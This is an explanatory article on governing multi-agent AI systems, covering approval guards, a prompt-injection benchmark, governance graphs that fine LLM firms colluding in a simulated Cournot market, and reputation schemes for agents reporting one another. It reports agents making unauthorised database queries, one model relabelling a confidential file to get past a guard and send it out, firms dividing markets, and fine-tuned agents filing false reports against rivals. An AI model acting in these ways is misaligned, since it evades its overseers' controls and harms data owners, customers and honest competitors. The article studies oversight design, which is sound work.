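One test used five agents that looked for links between drugs and health problems. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. With only written instructions, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mostly because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

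FORGE had a larger drawback in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. It cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents' success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. It is easier to write a correct policy for one database than for everything an office assistant might reasonably do.

A check can also consult the wrong record. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a planning agent a confidential file and a choice of specialists. Sending the file to another company earned 10 points but required approval, which reduced the payoff to 9. Using a specialist inside the company earned between 2 and 10. Four families of models played 384 episodes under each safeguard:

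| Safeguard | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 |

All 22 failures of the first guard came in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file could also change its label. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the policy blocked the external route, then relabelled the file and sent it. The manufacturer's ordering tool would have the same weakness if it relied on a price that the buyer typed in.

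No violations occurred under two of the safeguards. With the detailed written rule, agents never tried to break it. The second guard stopped attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task safely. The written rule was therefore enough in this setting, but adding more information to it produced seven violations, which is a reason to test any such text before relying on it.

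### Fines in a simulated market

A written rule did much worse in the market experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published in January 2026. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price $P_j$ of product $j$ falls as the firms' combined output $Q_j$ rises:

$$P_j = \alpha_j - \frac{Q_j}{\beta_j}$$

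Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can learn to divide the market so that each makes one product and leaves the other to its rival.

Figures from an earlier experiment, which this one replicates, show why firms are tempted to divide the market. Suppose $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 2$, and each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with a different product cheaper for each firm. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, and makes 60 units of it, each earns $1,800 a round and customers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63.

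The researchers graded collusion from tier 0 (none) to tier 4 (severe) by how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. They measured dominance by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example, the sum is 0.54 under competition and 1 under full division, an increase of 86%. Any increase above 80% counts as severe.

The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a fixed text prohibiting collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. The third used a governance graph, a public, machine-readable record of the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, and the consequences of each move. The graph follows the approach of electronic institutions in keeping the rules outside the agents, which here are language models.

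| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record, or a credit earned by two rounds of recovery |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | None, but a new concern can restart the process | The firm soon returns to Active |

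An ordinary program with no language model checked the market data for suspicious patterns, including high specialisation and firms that changed their output in step. A second program made only the moves the graph allowed and logged each one. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's.

Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

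| Measure | No restraint | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under the prohibition, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

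### Were the fines responsible?

The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Runs averaged nearly five fines each, so the threat of punishment alone often didn't deter firms. In the example above, dividing the market gains a firm $356 a round, and the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800 profit. On a simple one-round calculation, that fine deters the firm only if the chance of paying it exceeds 56%, whereas a 20% chance is enough if the fine takes the whole profit.

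The governed firms also received advice along with fines. Every notice included an instruction to diversify and a list of what the monitor looked for, and some gave the number of clean rounds a firm still needed. The written prohibition never changed, and it included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. A model could have improved simply by following the advice in the notices. That advice was close to the measure of success, since both the monitor and the tier depended on specialisation and concentration.

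The comparison also favours the governance graph because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of it in preliminary runs and dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, but describe no similar search for a better prohibition. The final results do come from new runs. In the preliminary runs they also varied the fines and credits separately, but they don't report the results. Two more regimes, one with the same notices and no fines and one with fines and no advice, would help to separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices and advice. For now, the experiment supports the package as a whole over a fixed prohibition.

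These results probably differ from Abdullah X's because the rules are of different kinds. An agent can recognise the single act of sending a file to another company more easily than market division, which is a pattern over many rounds and can look like normal specialisation, since even the competing firms in the example make more of their cheaper product. Abdullah X's agents also had an approved route that paid almost as well as the forbidden one. The €5,000 rule is more like the rule about the file, so a clear written version would probably prevent many unapproved orders by itself, and the block in the ordering tool would catch most of the rest.

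*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by much of the same team, argues that norms and penalties belong outside the agent because capable models may develop goals of their own and treat instructions as optional. This is a good argument for blocks and suspensions but a weaker one for fines, because an agent whose real goal isn't profit has little reason to avoid a fine.

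### When competitors report each other

The manufacturer can read its own order log, but a marketplace with thousands of agents may have to rely on them to report one another. Human regulators already encourage companies to do this. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. But competitors have a motive to file false reports.

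*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing in a shared lake. In each, half the agents were disposed to follow the norms and half were "bad". Some of the bad agents had been fine-tuned (given extra training) on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the settings. Others were given prompts ranging from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system.

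In the simplest mechanism, any report permanently removed the agent it named. In the social media and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. The mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as noncompliant ones. In the fishing game, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch.

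Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms, using the three settings and four kinds of bad agent. The score below measures how well each one removed violators while sparing compliant agents, and random removal would score 1:

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Remove the target only if a small language model confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
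| Same check, but remove the reporter if the report fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Give less weight to reporters with a poor record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Same, with a growing penalty for each false report | 1.77 | 4.47 |

In the fourth mechanism, an agent with $v$ confirmed and $f$ rejected reports has a reputation of

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of about 0.67. After one confirmed and two rejected reports, its reputation is 0.50, so an agent can keep some influence by mixing true reports with false ones. The fifth mechanism replaces $f$, the number of rejected reports, with $k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)$, so each further false report adds a larger penalty than the last. If $k$ is 3, the same record gives a reputation of 0.23.

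The growing penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked better against agents that lied constantly, but it also produced the worst result in the table, because honest agents and the model that checks them both sometimes make mistakes. The growing penalty is therefore the better choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect. The simulations don't include agents that write reports to fool the checking model, an obvious next move for a capable agent.

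### Market rules and more capable models

Some rules change conduct without blocking or penalising anything. *House Rules*, another 2026 study, combined a poker tournament, a market where agents trade code, and a public chat, and varied the rules over 39 runs. Removing public reviews of the code cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5, with the agents' instructions unchanged. Changing only the payment rule, so that buyers paid nothing, raised purchases from 12.2 to 32.0. More trade isn't necessarily better, since agents may take code they don't need when it is free. The effect of reviews is more relevant to the manufacturer, because its buyer might accept different offers, without any new instruction, if a marketplace published suppliers' delivery records.

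Much of this machinery would be needed only temporarily if better models solved the same problems. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared better rules with better models. In one task, agents had to identify one of 12 answers from 16 clue cards, but each agent saw only a few cards. With rules that shared out all the cards, checked each agent's report against its card and put the results in a common table, a model with 8 billion parameters beat an unassisted one with 70 billion by 58 percentage points, using the same number of model calls. When the rules left some cards out, the small model's accuracy fell to as little as 26%, and a better model would have lacked the same evidence.

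Han also simulated agents that could misreport what they knew for private gain. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a larger gain than from a step up in the agents' ability. When audits couldn't tell true reports from false ones, penalties of any size had no effect. That follows from the design, because the penalties depended on detection, but real systems can easily have the same flaw. For example, a rule that the buyer must choose "the best available supplier" is hard to enforce if nobody records which other offers the buyer saw.

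These audited agents were programs written to respond to incentives. When Han gave language models the same opportunity, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether audits change a language model's behaviour.

Stronger models made some of the rules unnecessary. In three tasks, including working out which records were current, the model received all the raw information. The rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot, Gemini 2.5 Pro less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not at all. Rules that only organise information may therefore lose their value as models improve. The approval rule is different because the buyer can't give itself finance's authority, however capable it becomes.

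### Answering for conduct

Suppose the buyer orders the sensors on Wednesday without approval, and the log shows that it had received a forged message from "finance". A fine would do nothing about the forgery. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe accountability as a relationship in which one party can require another to explain its conduct. First the agent gives an account. Then the other party questions it, and the agent can defend what it did. Finally the other party reaches a judgement and may order a remedy. They adopt four kinds of remedy from research on public services:

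| Remedy | For the unapproved order |
|---|---|
| Redress | Finance reviews the order and either approves or cancels it |
| Compensation | The manufacturer pays the supplier's costs if it cancels |
| Sanction | The buyer's spending limit falls for a month |
| Guarantee against repetition | The ordering tool starts to check which account sent an approval |

If the forgery was convincing, the sanction is the least useful of the four.

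Their example is set after an imagined earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late because of an obstacle that wasn't on its map. When the human operator asks why it didn't request a new map, it answers that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The fault was in the rule, so the operator lowers the threshold to one hour, orders more frequent mapping, and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for it. A few days later several drones fail, and the operator has to answer for these changes to a supervisor, who finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

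Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a tested system. The robots in their story give true explanations, but a language model's are less reliable, so finance should check the buyer's explanation against the saved prompt, messages and tool calls.

### Monitors, mistakes and new identities

Monitoring and sanctions give power to whoever runs the monitor. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to overlook a supplier's breaches, and a supplier that ran the monitor might be too quick to find buyers in breach. Publishing the rules and logging every decision, as in the Cournot experiment, lets the parties check individual penalties, but somebody still chooses the thresholds. Two companies should agree on the thresholds in advance and name an outside party to hear appeals. Inside the manufacturer, people whose targets depend on fast purchasing shouldn't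 review the monitor's decisions.

Even an honest monitor will penalise some agents wrongly, and when breaches are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders break a rule, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the proper orders. It will flag 18 real breaches and 49 proper orders, so 73% of its alarms will be mistakes. That many mistaken penalties could make the buyer too cautious to order anything, which Idowu and colleagues call over-deterrence. If agents can penalise one another, a mistake may also provoke retaliation. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, lists such "punishment cascades" among the failures that researchers should test for. It also argues that sanctions need to be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

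Starting with mild penalties reduces the damage. The Cournot programs rejected 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for enough rounds in a row. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, has a quarantine that reduces an agent's voting weight and sends its contributions to a low-priority review queue. The quarantine doesn't count towards heavier penalties, and the agent can return to full participation once someone repairs the fault. A person could review the buyer's flagged orders before they affected the spending limit.

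A penalty also has to stay with the agent that earned it. Idowu and colleagues point out that an owner can copy an agent, alter it slightly and redeploy it at almost no cost. Under Ye and Steinhardt's reputation score, an agent that had fallen to 0.23 could return under a new name at 0.67, so owners outside a simulation would be tempted to do this. *Deliberative Curation* limits the influence of newcomers, which makes a new identity less valuable but also holds back honest newcomers. It also holds the deployer responsible for its agent's actions. Penalizing the company is the better solution in most markets, because a company can't rename itself as easily as it can rename an agent, and it can repair or replace the model.

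If a manufacturer reduces its purchasing agent's spending limit after a breach and then replaces the agent's model, it is harder to decide whether the reduced limit should still apply. If the old model caused the breach, it might be right to restore the full limit. If a badly designed approval channel caused it, the new model faces the same problem, and the limit should stay low until somebody fixes the channel.
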